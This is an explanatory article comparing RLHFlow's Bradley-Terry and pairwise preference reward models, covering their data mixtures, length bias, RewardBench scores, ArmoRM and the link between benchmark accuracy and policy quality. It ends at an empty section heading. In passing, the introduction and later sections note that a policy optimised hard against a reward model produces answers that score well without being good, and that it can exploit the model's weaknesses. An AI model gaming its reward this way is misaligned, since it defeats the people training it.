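# Tong Zhang and RLHFlow on Bradley-Terry and pairwise preference reward models

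## What did Tong Zhang and RLHFlow release, and how does each kind of model judge an answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. During training, a second model, called a reward model, rates or compares answers in place of human judges. In 2024 Tong Zhang, a machine learning researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and colleagues there and at Salesforce released several open reward models under the name RLHFlow. One kind, the Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model, gives each answer a single score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other. The other kind, the pairwise preference model, takes a prompt and two answers together and predicts the chance that the first is preferred. The main model of each kind starts from the same chat model,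 Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which makes the two easier to compare.

### Why comparisons, and why a stand-in

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to rate the language model's answers and adjust the language model (called the "policy") towards higher ratings, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, heavy optimisation against it tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

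The human data mostly consists of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks one as preferred, which yields a preference pair. The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores, repeated in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is that people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Some projects collect finer gradations. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. A preference is also only relative, so the chosen answer may still be wrong.

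Dong and colleagues express this mathematically with what they call a preference oracle. For any prompt x and any two answers a₁ and a₂, the oracle gives the probability P(a₁ ≻ a₂ | x) that a rater prefers a₁, and each label is like one toss of a coin with that bias. If 70 raters in 100 would pick the first answer, the probability is 0.7, and a single label for the pair will record the minority view 30% of the time. Both kinds of RLHFlow model are trained to estimate this probability.

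Ideally a representative group of people would supply these judgements throughout training, but that is expensive. Lambert says that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. Lambert also says that even in 2026, many new projects skip human data collection and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

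The recipe in *RLHF Workflow* made the problem worse because it is "online", meaning that the policy keeps generating new answers during training and something has to judge them. Dong and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. That is 320,000 new answers a round, far more than an open project could pay people to read. Training once on a fixed set of old comparisons would cover few of the answers that a changing policy will generate.

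So they trained a stand-in on existing open preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI models, and used it to label the new answers. They conjecture that this helps, even though the stand-in has seen only the old data, because a model that discriminates between answers usually generalises better than one that has to write them. They also had a precedent in work by a team at Snorkel AI, which had used a pairwise model of 0.4 billion parameters to guide repeated rounds of training. The resulting chat model reached a 26.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. That is decent evidence that a small judge can give a useful training signal, but weaker evidence about human preferences, because AlpacaEval 2 also uses a model, GPT-4, as its judge.

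### Who built the models, and when

The arguments about reward models in *RLHF Workflow* and its companion theory paper are joint work rather than Tong Zhang's personal view. *RLHF Workflow* lists Zhang and Caiming Xiong of Salesforce as project leads. Its authorship statement says that six senior authors, including Zhang, advised the junior authors, provided computing resources and made suggestions about experiments and writing. The companion paper on pairwise preferences, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), describes much the same role for Zhang and Nan Jiang.

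Younger researchers did most of the hands-on work. According to Dong and colleagues, Wei Xiong wrote the code for the BT model, ran most of the training experiments for both kinds of model and delivered the released pairwise model. Hanze Dong delivered the released BT model. Haoxiang Wang began the training code for the pairwise model and ran experiments on both kinds. Bo Pang ran most of the final experiments on the policy.

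The releases began before the paper. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the edit history of *RM-Gemma-2B*, from the account weqweasdas, starts on 25 February 2024. The same account added files for a larger model, *RM-Gemma-7B*, on 29 February. Both build on Gemma, Google's family of open models. On 23 March, Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) published a blog post on how to train such reward models. RLHFlow's collection page *RM-Bradley-Terry* (2024) also includes RM-Mistral-7B, which is built on an open model from the French company Mistral and was last updated on 31 March.

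The Llama 3 models came next. The BT model is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and its host account, sfairXC (2024), dates its benchmark results to 20 April. The pairwise model is pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B. *RLHF Workflow* describes how the team trained both. It appeared in May 2024 and later that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### One score per answer

The idea behind the BT model is much older than chatbots. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. Suppose every item has a hidden positive strength p. The chance that item 1 beats item 2 is then its share of the combined strength, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Strengths have to stay positive, which is a nuisance when a neural network produces them, so the usual move is to write each one as the exponential of a score r that can take any value. The formula becomes

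P(a₁ ≻ a₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If two answers score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would pick the first answer about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. The two answers in a training pair share a prompt, so the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction on those pairs. The training objective therefore doesn't make a 1.2 on a cooking question comparable with a 1.2 on a coding question.

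Dong and colleagues built the model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They chose the Instruct version because no other checkpoint was available to them early in the project. The last layer of such a model normally turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They replaced that layer with a linear "head" that outputs one number. Lambert explains that the head usually takes the representation at the final token, by which point the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer.

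Training then works on one preference pair at a time. The model scores the preferred answer (r_w) and, separately, the rejected one (r_l), and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater preferred the first answer and about 1.31 if the rater preferred the other. Equal scores give 0.69. Each training step adjusts the parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The strength of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, which is 0.27 in the example and only 0.05 for a pair where the model already gives the right answer 95% probability. The loss has no target value for any single score, so training fits the scores only to the comparisons.

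The reported training settings are one pass through the data, 512 pairs per update and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which warms up over the first 3% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. One pass is standard for reward models because more tends to overfit. The sample code from sfairXC takes one conversation and returns one raw score. To get a probability, a developer has to score two answers, subtract one score from the other and apply a sigmoid to the difference.

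Dong and colleagues write that the Bradley-Terry model may not fully capture complex human preferences, but they defend it as a useful approximation that turns RLHF into the familiar problem of maximising a reward. Because the model gives each answer a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Two answers at once

The pairwise model compares two answers by predicting the next token, without using a hidden score. RLHFlow credits the design to SLiC-HF, a 2023 method from Google. The developers keep the ordinary last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and write the comparison as text, with the prompt under the label "context", followed by one answer under "response A" and the other under "response B". The correct continuation is the letter A if the first answer is preferred and B if it is not. Training is then ordinary fine-tuning on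 instructions and their correct replies.

To get a probability out, they look at how likely the model finds each of the two letters as the next token and rescale:

P(a₁ ≻ a₂ | x) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The prediction is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Ye and colleagues describe using p_A itself as the prediction, which would give 0.60 here. The gap should be small in practice, because a model fine-tuned only on the answers A and B should put almost all its probability on those two letters.

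This formula also contains a sigmoid. A language model computes a raw number for each token, the logit, before it produces probabilities, and p_A/(p_A + p_B) equals σ(logit A − logit B). Both kinds of model therefore use a sigmoid to turn the difference between two numbers into a probability. In the BT model each number depends only on the prompt and one answer, whereas in the pairwise model both logits depend on the whole text. The main argument for the pairwise format is that this lets the network compare the two solutions line by line before it outputs a letter.

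The developers trained the pairwise model much like the BT model, with one pass over the data and the same shape of learning-rate schedule. The peak rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶. They packed the examples into blocks of 3,072 tokens and used 128 blocks per update. Ye and colleagues report twice that learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for their own pairwise model on Llama 3, so anyone reproducing the work needs to check which run they are copying. They say they tuned the data mixture and settings mainly for the BT model, over more than 2,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, and reused most of them for the pairwise model. They expect the pairwise model would do better if tuned separately.

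The pairwise model reads two answers together, so one has to come first, and the model may favour whichever is in slot A. The BT model cannot have this position bias. To counter the bias, Dong and colleagues randomised the order of the answers in the training data. Slot A then holds the better answer about half the time, so always replying "A" is no better than guessing.

That reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the first answer was in slot A and came out at 0.75. If the two answers were swapped, a consistent model would give A 0.20 and B 0.60, so the first answer, now in slot B, would keep its 0.75. But the model might return 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B. The first answer's chance would then be 0.36/0.80, or 0.45, and the model would have picked slot A both times. The training loss doesn't prevent this, because it never compares the two orderings of the same pair. The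 theory in Ye and colleagues assumes that slot A's chances in the two orderings always sum to one, which a trained network only approximates. A BT model satisfies this automatically, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1.

RLHFlow corrects for the remaining position bias when the model is used. The sample code on the model card runs every pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities for the same answer, which in the example gives (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60. The average no longer depends on which answer came first, but it hides whether the two orders disagreed, since two probabilities of 0.60 would give the same result. Running both orders also doubles the computation.

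Computation matters more when there are many answers to rank. For 16 answers to a prompt, a BT model needs 16 runs and a sort. A pairwise model needs 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 runs if it judges each pair in both orders. RLHFlow recommends a knockout tournament instead, which finds a winner in 15 comparisons but does not produce a full ranking.

Dong and colleagues used the BT model to train their own policy, partly because it required less compute. Their policies had also begun to write increasingly long answers, and a length penalty is easy to subtract from the score that a BT model gives each answer, whereas a pairwise model gives no such score. They also judged the two models comparable on everything except reasoning, and left a fuller comparison for future work.

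## What data were the models trained on, and whose preferences does it record?

Both Llama 3 models were trained on the same mixture of ten open datasets, about 850,000 preference pairs in all. People labelled roughly a third of the pairs, and OpenAI's GPT models, mostly GPT-4, labelled the rest.

### The two mixtures

Dong and colleagues compare two training sets, mix1 and mix2. Mix1 has four sources: HH-RLHF (human comparisons of answers from an early Claude model), SHP (Reddit comments and their votes), UltraFeedback (GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers) and Summarization (human comparisons of summaries, from 2020). Their baseline UltraRM-13B, an earlier open reward model, was trained on essentially the same mix.

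They trained both released models on mix2, which drops the summaries, keeps the other three sources and adds seven more. Roughly four-fifths of the added pairs are about mathematics, code or safety.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share | Answers written by | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 40.1% | Language models | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 19.1% | Language models | GPT-4 |
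| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | 13.6% | Language model | People |
| SHP | 93,301 | 11.0% | People | People |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | 5.9% | Language models | GPT-3.5 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 4.4% | Language model | People |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 26,874 | 3.2% | Language models | People |
| Capybara | 14,811 | 1.7% | Language models | GPT-4 |
| OpenOrca | 6,926 | 0.8% | Language models | GPT-4 |
| Argilla-Math | 2,418 | 0.3% | Language models | GPT-4 |

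The name "mix2" is easy to confuse with "mixture 2" from Xiong and colleagues' March 2024 blog post. Mixture 2 contained only general chat data from six sources. Their trials on the small Gemma-2B model show why the later mixture needed more than chat data. A reward model trained on general chat alone picked the safer answer 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Adding PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset of about 30,000 pairs, raised that to 80%.

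A run with 150,000 safety pairs reached 80% on safety, the same as the run with 30,000, but its accuracy on reasoning was 70% instead of 82%. According to the results table, the run with 150,000 pairs also used an older, smaller chat mixture, so the safety data may not explain the whole drop.

### Cleaning and counting the pairs

The developers deleted roughly 10% of the original data. They removed conversations with empty turns and pairs whose labels contradicted other information in the dataset. For datasets with numerical scores, they also dropped ties and pairs with a small margin, because such labels tend to be noisy. For SHP, they kept a pair only if one comment had more than twice the score of the other, and they took at most five pairs per prompt.

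The filter that drops close calls tends to remove pairs on which raters would split almost evenly, so a model trained on the remaining pairs may predict stronger preferences than people actually have.

The way the developers paired answers also affects whose preferences count most. When a prompt had several answers, they used every possible comparison except ties. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, so a prompt can yield six pairs, and after cleaning it yielded 5.3 on average. Xiong and colleagues had tried pairing the best answer with one random other answer, and found that using all the pairs worked better. But using all the pairs also gives GPT-4's preferences more weight. People labelled the answers to 48% of the prompts in mix2, but only 32% of the pairs.

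The table adds up to 848,965 pairs, while RLHFlow lists the public release, preference_700K, at about 700,000. The published counts suggest two possible reasons for the gap:

- The March blog post counted 267,416 UltraFeedback pairs, about 73,000 fewer than the later paper. If the release used the older version, that would explain about half of the difference.
- Some versions of the mixture have fewer sources. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, used eight, without CodeUltraFeedback and Argilla-Math. That removes another 53,000 pairs.

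Together, the two explanations would still leave about 24,000 pairs unexplained, and neither is confirmed. If the release is a subset of the ten datasets, though, GPT models labelled at least 61% of it, even assuming they had labelled every missing pair.

Other projects also use RLHFlow's datasets, so the exact contents matter beyond RLHFlow's own users. OpenRLHF, an open-source project for this kind of training, built a reward model on a copy of preference_700K. A second model, OpenRLHF's *Llama 3 8b rm mixture*, uses RLHFlow's earlier release of about 555,000 pairs, which combines the March "mixture 2" with safety data. PyTorch's *preference datasets*, part of the guide to the fine-tuning library torchtune, uses preference_700K as its worked example. The library also loads RLHFlow's cleaned copy of part of HH-RLHF by default, according to PyTorch's *hh_rlhf_helpful_dataset*.

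### How much of this is human preference?

GPT models labelled 68% of the pairs counted in the table, and people labelled 32%. UltraFeedback alone supplies 40% of all the pairs. Its creators collected answers from a range of models and had GPT-4 rate each one for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. RLHFlow's developers then turned the ratings into pairs. A reward model that fits these pairs well has learned to predict which answer GPT-4 would rate higher.

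The 68% includes UltraInteract, the second-largest source, which pairs correct steps or solutions with incorrect ones on multi-step reasoning problems. Its labels mostly record whether an answer is right, not GPT-4's taste, so a person and GPT-4 should usually agree on them. With UltraInteract counted separately, about 49% of the pairs record a GPT model's judgement of quality, 32% record human judgements and 19% record correctness.

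The third of the data that comes from people also includes several kinds of judgement. In HH-RLHF, people read two chatbot answers and chose one, as in the usual description of RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also used paired answers, but annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, and its creators merged the two judgements. In HelpSteer, people scored single answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and the pairs come from comparing those scores. SHP records which of two comments Reddit users voted up more. These comments were written by people in forums about baking, engineering or academic life, and their scores may depend on when they appeared as well as how good they were. Only HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which together supply about one pair in six, contain direct human comparisons of two chatbot answers.

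This limits what either RLHFlow model can show about human preferences. The training format doesn't include who labelled each pair. Where people and GPT-4 would disagree about similar answers, training pulls the model towards whichever labelled more of the examples, usually GPT-4. If the pairwise model fits this mixture better than the BT model does, it may only be better at predicting GPT-4's preferences.

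In the companion paper on pairwise preferences, Ye and colleagues are less concerned about AI labels. They list the ability to capture feedback from models such as GPT-4 as an advantage of the pairwise approach, and they suggest that GPT-4's judgements may reflect real user experience more accurately. That could be true, but the make-up of the data mixture is not evidence for it. Testing it would require comparing GPT-4's choices with those of actual users.

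Mathematics and code make up about 25% of mix2, mostly through UltraInteract. But Ye and colleagues describe their training set as rather limited in both, and treat reasoning as a test of how well a reward model handles unfamiliar material. That description fits the older chat mixtures much better than mix2.

### Do the models just prefer longer answers?

One suspected reason why RLHFlow's policies wrote ever longer answers is length bias, a reward model's tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality. To measure this bias, Dong and colleagues had their starting policy write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts (eight according to their text, 16 according to the figure caption). They calculated the correlation between score and length among the answers to each prompt. It would be 1 if scores rose in a straight line with length and 0 if there were no linear relationship. The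 average correlation was 0.06 for RLHFlow's BT model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B.

They think the difference may come partly from Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract, where the preferred answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones. This is plausible, since those datasets supply 22% of the pairs. But the preferred answers in mix2 are still longer overall, averaging about 259 tokens to the rejected answers' 224 when weighted by the number of pairs. In UltraFeedback the averages are 280 and 211, and in SHP the preferred comments are almost twice as long as the rejected ones.

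A positive correlation isn't proof of bias, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and a low average doesn't rule out bias in other settings. Ye, Zheng and Zhang found a strong correlation between score and length in a BT model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on RM-Bench, where the answers vary in style by design, so their result isn't directly comparable with the 0.06. The RLHFlow study didn't measure this correlation for the pairwise model, so it doesn't show whether reading two answers together increases or reduces length bias.

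### What happened when the scores trained a policy

Even a weak preference for length can matter once a policy trains on it. In each round, the BT model ranked the policy's answers to a prompt, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Choosing the extremes gives any bias in the ranking more influence, and the next round starts from a policy that has already moved in that direction.To counter this, Dong and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from each score:

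adjusted score = r − 0.001 × (number of characters).

An extra 1,000 characters therefore lowers an answer's score by one point, which reduces its chance of being preferred in an otherwise even match from 50% to 27%. They trained one policy with this length penalty, one without it, and a third using UltraRM-13B to score answers.

| Reward model that ranked the answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Mean answer length |
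|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's BT model | 31.3% | 29.1% | 656 |
| RLHFlow's BT model with length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7% | 24.3% | 745 |

The penalty cut the average response length by 42%. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts with no length correction, by 7.0. On tests with checkable answers, the policy trained with the penalty improved at coding, from 64.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval and from 60.8% to 62.4% on MBPP, but fell from 80.7% to 78.8% on the school mathematics problems of GSM-8K.

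Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers and needs its own length correction. They point out that the wordy policy trained with UltraRM-13B beat the concise one on that benchmark. That result fits their explanation, but it would also fit if harder prompts need longer answers. Scores also depend on the judge's settings. Under another AlpacaEval 2 configuration, which agrees better with human evaluation, the policy trained without the penalty scored 37.2% instead of 31.3%, a difference almost as large as the gain from the penalty.

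The poor AlpacaEval 2 result for UltraRM-13B does not establish that mix2 is better than mix1, because the two reward models also differ in their starting models. UltraRM-13B is built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while RLHFlow's model starts from the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The stronger starting model could explain some of the gap, and the experiment has no run that separates its effect from that of the data. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM-13B is weak at reasoning and gives a poor signal on reasoning questions, for instance by favouring code with many comments that look helpful but add nothing.

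## What did the RewardBench results show?

The pairwise model beat the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, 85.7 to 83.6, with most of the difference coming from pairs about mathematics and code. In June 2024, some of the same researchers published ArmoRM, a model that gives each answer one score and still beat both earlier models.

### What the benchmark contains

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested a reward model on held-out parts of old preference datasets. Raters disagree so often in the best-known of these that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024). Their benchmark instead has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, and a person has checked that one answer really is better. The pairs fall into four categories:

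- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a good answer against a clearly weaker one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo's answer against that of a small early open model.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains trick questions and subtle differences. The worse answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740 pairs) rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also rewards answering harmless requests that happen to contain alarming words.
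- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and correct solutions to mathematics problems against wrong ones.

A fifth category, Prior Sets, holds about 17,000 pairs from four older test sets, including parts of SHP and of Anthropic's helpfulness data. It gets half weight because the labels are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. The overall score is therefore

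(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although there are more than twice as many code pairs.

A BT model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the better answer has the higher score. A pairwise model produces no separate scores, so it gets the pair right if it gives the better answer a probability above one half. Position bias can affect that result unless the evaluator averages both orders. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right in either case. The margin doesn't matter, so giving the better answer a probability of 51% counts the same as giving it 99%. RewardBench therefore tests how well a model ranks answers, but not the accuracy of the probabilities that both RLHFlow models learned to estimate.

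### Where the two models differ

The two Llama 3 models share a starting model and the mix2 training data. Ye and colleagues also trained a matching pair on Gemma-2B, which is about a quarter of the size. The "untrained" row shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompted to act as a judge, with no preference training.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
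| Llama 3, untrained | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3, BT | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3, pairwise | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 74.6 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2B, BT | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 | – | – |
| Gemma-2B, pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 | – | – |

For the Llama 3 models the formula gives

- BT: (99.4 + 65.1 + 87.8 + 86.4 + 37.45) / 4.5 = 83.6
- pairwise: (98.3 + 65.8 + 89.7 + 94.7 + 37.3) / 4.5 = 85.7

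The two models' overall scores differ by 2.1 points. The 8.3-point difference in Reasoning, divided by the total category weight of 4.5, accounts for about 1.8 of those points. Safety adds 0.4 and Chat Hard adds 0.2, while Chat reduces the gap by 0.2 and Prior Sets reduces it by almost nothing.

The BT model leads on Chat by only four pairs, and the pairwise model leads on Chat Hard by only three. But the Reasoning gap is roughly four standard errors, even if all six versions of each coding problem count as one question, so luck in the choice of test questions is a poor explanation for it.

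One plausible reason for the gap is the design of the code pairs. Lambert and colleagues note that the correct and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens. The pairwise model can compare the two versions directly, whereas a BT model has to detect the bug from one version alone. RLHFlow did not test this explanation in either paper.

The two Gemma models show the same pattern, differing by 6.5 points on Reasoning and by at most 1.6 points in every other category. This makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of Llama 3. Both Gemma models and the untrained Llama 3 scored below chance on Chat Hard, so the category's tricks do work on weak judges.

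In most categories, training mattered more than the choice between the BT and pairwise formats. Either kind of training raised Llama 3's Chat Hard score by about 21 points and its Safety score by 16 to 18. The choice of format made a large difference only on Reasoning, where the BT model gained 13 points and the pairwise model gained 21.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Published scores for the same RLHFlow model differ by up to about two points between papers and model cards. Dong and colleagues give the BT model 86.4 on Reasoning, while Ye and colleagues give their Llama 3 BT model 87.8. Using the second score would shrink the Reasoning gap from 8.3 points to 7.0. The pairwise model's 1.9-point lead on Safety is about the size of these discrepancies, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Neither paper reports repeated training runs with different random seeds, so it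 is also unclear how much retraining would change the scores.

If the decision to tune the settings mainly for the BT model biased the result, it probably did so against the pairwise model.

A harder problem is that the two models differ in learning rate and batch size as well as in the number of answers they read, and only the pairwise model keeps Llama 3's original output layer. Keeping that layer could account for some of the gain on Reasoning, and the published results don't separate that effect from the benefit of seeing both answers.

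Ye and colleagues interpret the pairwise model's lead on Reasoning as a sign that it may generalise better to unfamiliar material. But mix2 includes UltraInteract pairs, so it is at least as plausible that the pairwise model learned more from reasoning data it had seen.

Dong and colleagues also compare their BT model with UltraRM-13B, which their table lists as "LLaMA-2-13B, mix1". UltraRM-13B has both an older data mixture and an older starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It scored 55.0 on Safety and 62.4 on Reasoning, far below the BT model's 87.8 and 86.4. Dong and colleagues credit the extra safety and reasoning data, along with the stronger starting model. Their table suggests that the starting model accounts for much of the gap, since Llama 3 already scored 71.3 and 73.5 without reward-model training.

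Data probably still mattered for Safety. Lambert and colleagues found that UltraRM-13B scored the refusal above the answer in only 18% of one set of pairs about dangerous requests, and scored the answer above the refusal in 95% of pairs where the request was harmless. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to reward helpfulness and little else.

Two BT models from the same developers can also differ by more than the BT and pairwise models do. The earlier BT model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 77.0 on Reasoning, 9.4 points below the Llama 3 version, and 79.3 overall, 4.3 points below it.

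### ArmoRM and its single score

Wang, Xiong, Tong Zhang and two colleagues described ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They objected that nobody can see why an ordinary reward model gives an answer a high score, and that turning ratings into preference pairs loses information, since a 5 against a 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2.

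ArmoRM therefore learns from the ratings themselves. The developers froze RLHFlow's Llama 3 BT model and added a layer that predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. To correct for this, the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference dataset.

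A small "gating" network then reads the prompt and decides how much each rating should count. Safety can weigh heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The weights g are never negative and sum to 1, and the answer's score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings r′:

score = g₁(x) r′₁ + g₂(x) r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉.

The developers trained the gating network on preference pairs, with the same kind of loss as a BT model.

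ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, close to the 89.3 of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model. It beat the pairwise model by 2.6 points on Reasoning, where it scored 97.3, and by 11 points on Chat Hard, where it scored 76.8. It did slightly worse than both earlier models on Chat and Prior Sets.

ArmoRM reached high accuracy on Reasoning even though it gives each answer a single score. Because the BT model's network stayed frozen while ArmoRM was trained, its internal representation must already have held much of what ArmoRM needed to tell good reasoning from bad, although the BT model's own score used it less well. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format either, because ArmoRM learned from ratings in eight datasets and pairs in ten, and the pairwise model didn't get the same extra training.

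### Where the scores stand now

RewardBench scores have since climbed close to the ceiling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a family of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI that they trained "using only the Bradley-Terry objective". The main 8-billion-parameter version scored 96.4, against 90.4 for ArmoRM in the same table. (ArmoRM's figure differs from the 89.0 above, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.)

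The big change was in the data. Skywork trained its models on 26 million pairs, about 30 times as many as mix2 contains, after people and language models had checked the data at length. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score across benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues also compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that those with modified loss functions did worse on average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

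Because top scores were already close to the maximum, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder test, *RewardBench 2* (2025). It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the model has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing scores only 25%. New categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and questions with several right answers. For example, if the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer.

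Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new test, with ArmoRM dropping to 66.5. The format suits models that give each answer a score. A pairwise model needs at least three comparisons to pick a winner from four answers, and it produces no score margins for the questions with several right answers.

In the *RewardBench 2* ranking, updated after Skywork's release, the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model is first at 84.1. A 72-billion-parameter language model used as a judge is second at 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5. The general-purpose models on the list date from 2025, so the ranking can't show which model leads in late 2026.

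### Do higher scores lead to better chatbots?

A reward model is used to train a policy, so its benchmark accuracy matters mainly if it predicts how good that policy will be. Frick, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether it does in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

The project summary for *Preference Proxy Evaluations* describes an experiment with nine reward models. The researchers generated 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used each reward model to select preferred answers. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's selections using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly from preference pairs. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

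Among these top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM have almost the same RewardBench score, yet the policy trained with Nvidia's model came last of the nine, at 1172 on the Arena's rating scale, while ArmoRM's policy reached 1189. ArmoRM's policy was only slightly better than Llama with no further training, at 1178, and the confidence intervals overlap. The study is small, with nine reward models, one starting policy and one training method, but it is one of the few to judge the resulting policies by human votes.

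Accuracy did predict the result when Frick and colleagues measured it on a different set of pairs, taken from real votes on Chatbot Arena. It predicted best when they used a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. ArmoRM did poorly on the hard prompts in this set, agreeing with the human voters 60.6% of the time, against 59.8% for NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that presumably picks the longer answer.

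Liu and colleagues also found that RewardBench scores generally rise with scores on other benchmarks, but that improving from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench does not reliably bring higher scores on the others. The BT model, the pairwise model and ArmoRM all score in that range.

How well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness also depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87). They then used 17 reward models for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but among the decent ones a higher RewardBench 2 score made little difference.

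Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models mattered more. When they did not, PPO results dropped sharply, even with top-scoring reward models. RLHFlow's recipe has this kind of mismatch, since its reward models start from Meta's Instruct model and its policy starts from a version of Llama 3 that the team fine-tuned. But the recipe uses a form of DPO, and its policy still improved a great deal, so the PPO finding may not apply.

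*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more general reason for the weak link between ranking accuracy and policy quality. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake against a reward model, but different mistakes affect the policy differently during training. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies. Neither the Berkeley experiment nor the PPO runs included RLHFlow's pairwise model, so they don't show whether its eight-point lead on Reasoning would produce a better policy.

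## Does a pairwise model capture human preferences better than a single score?

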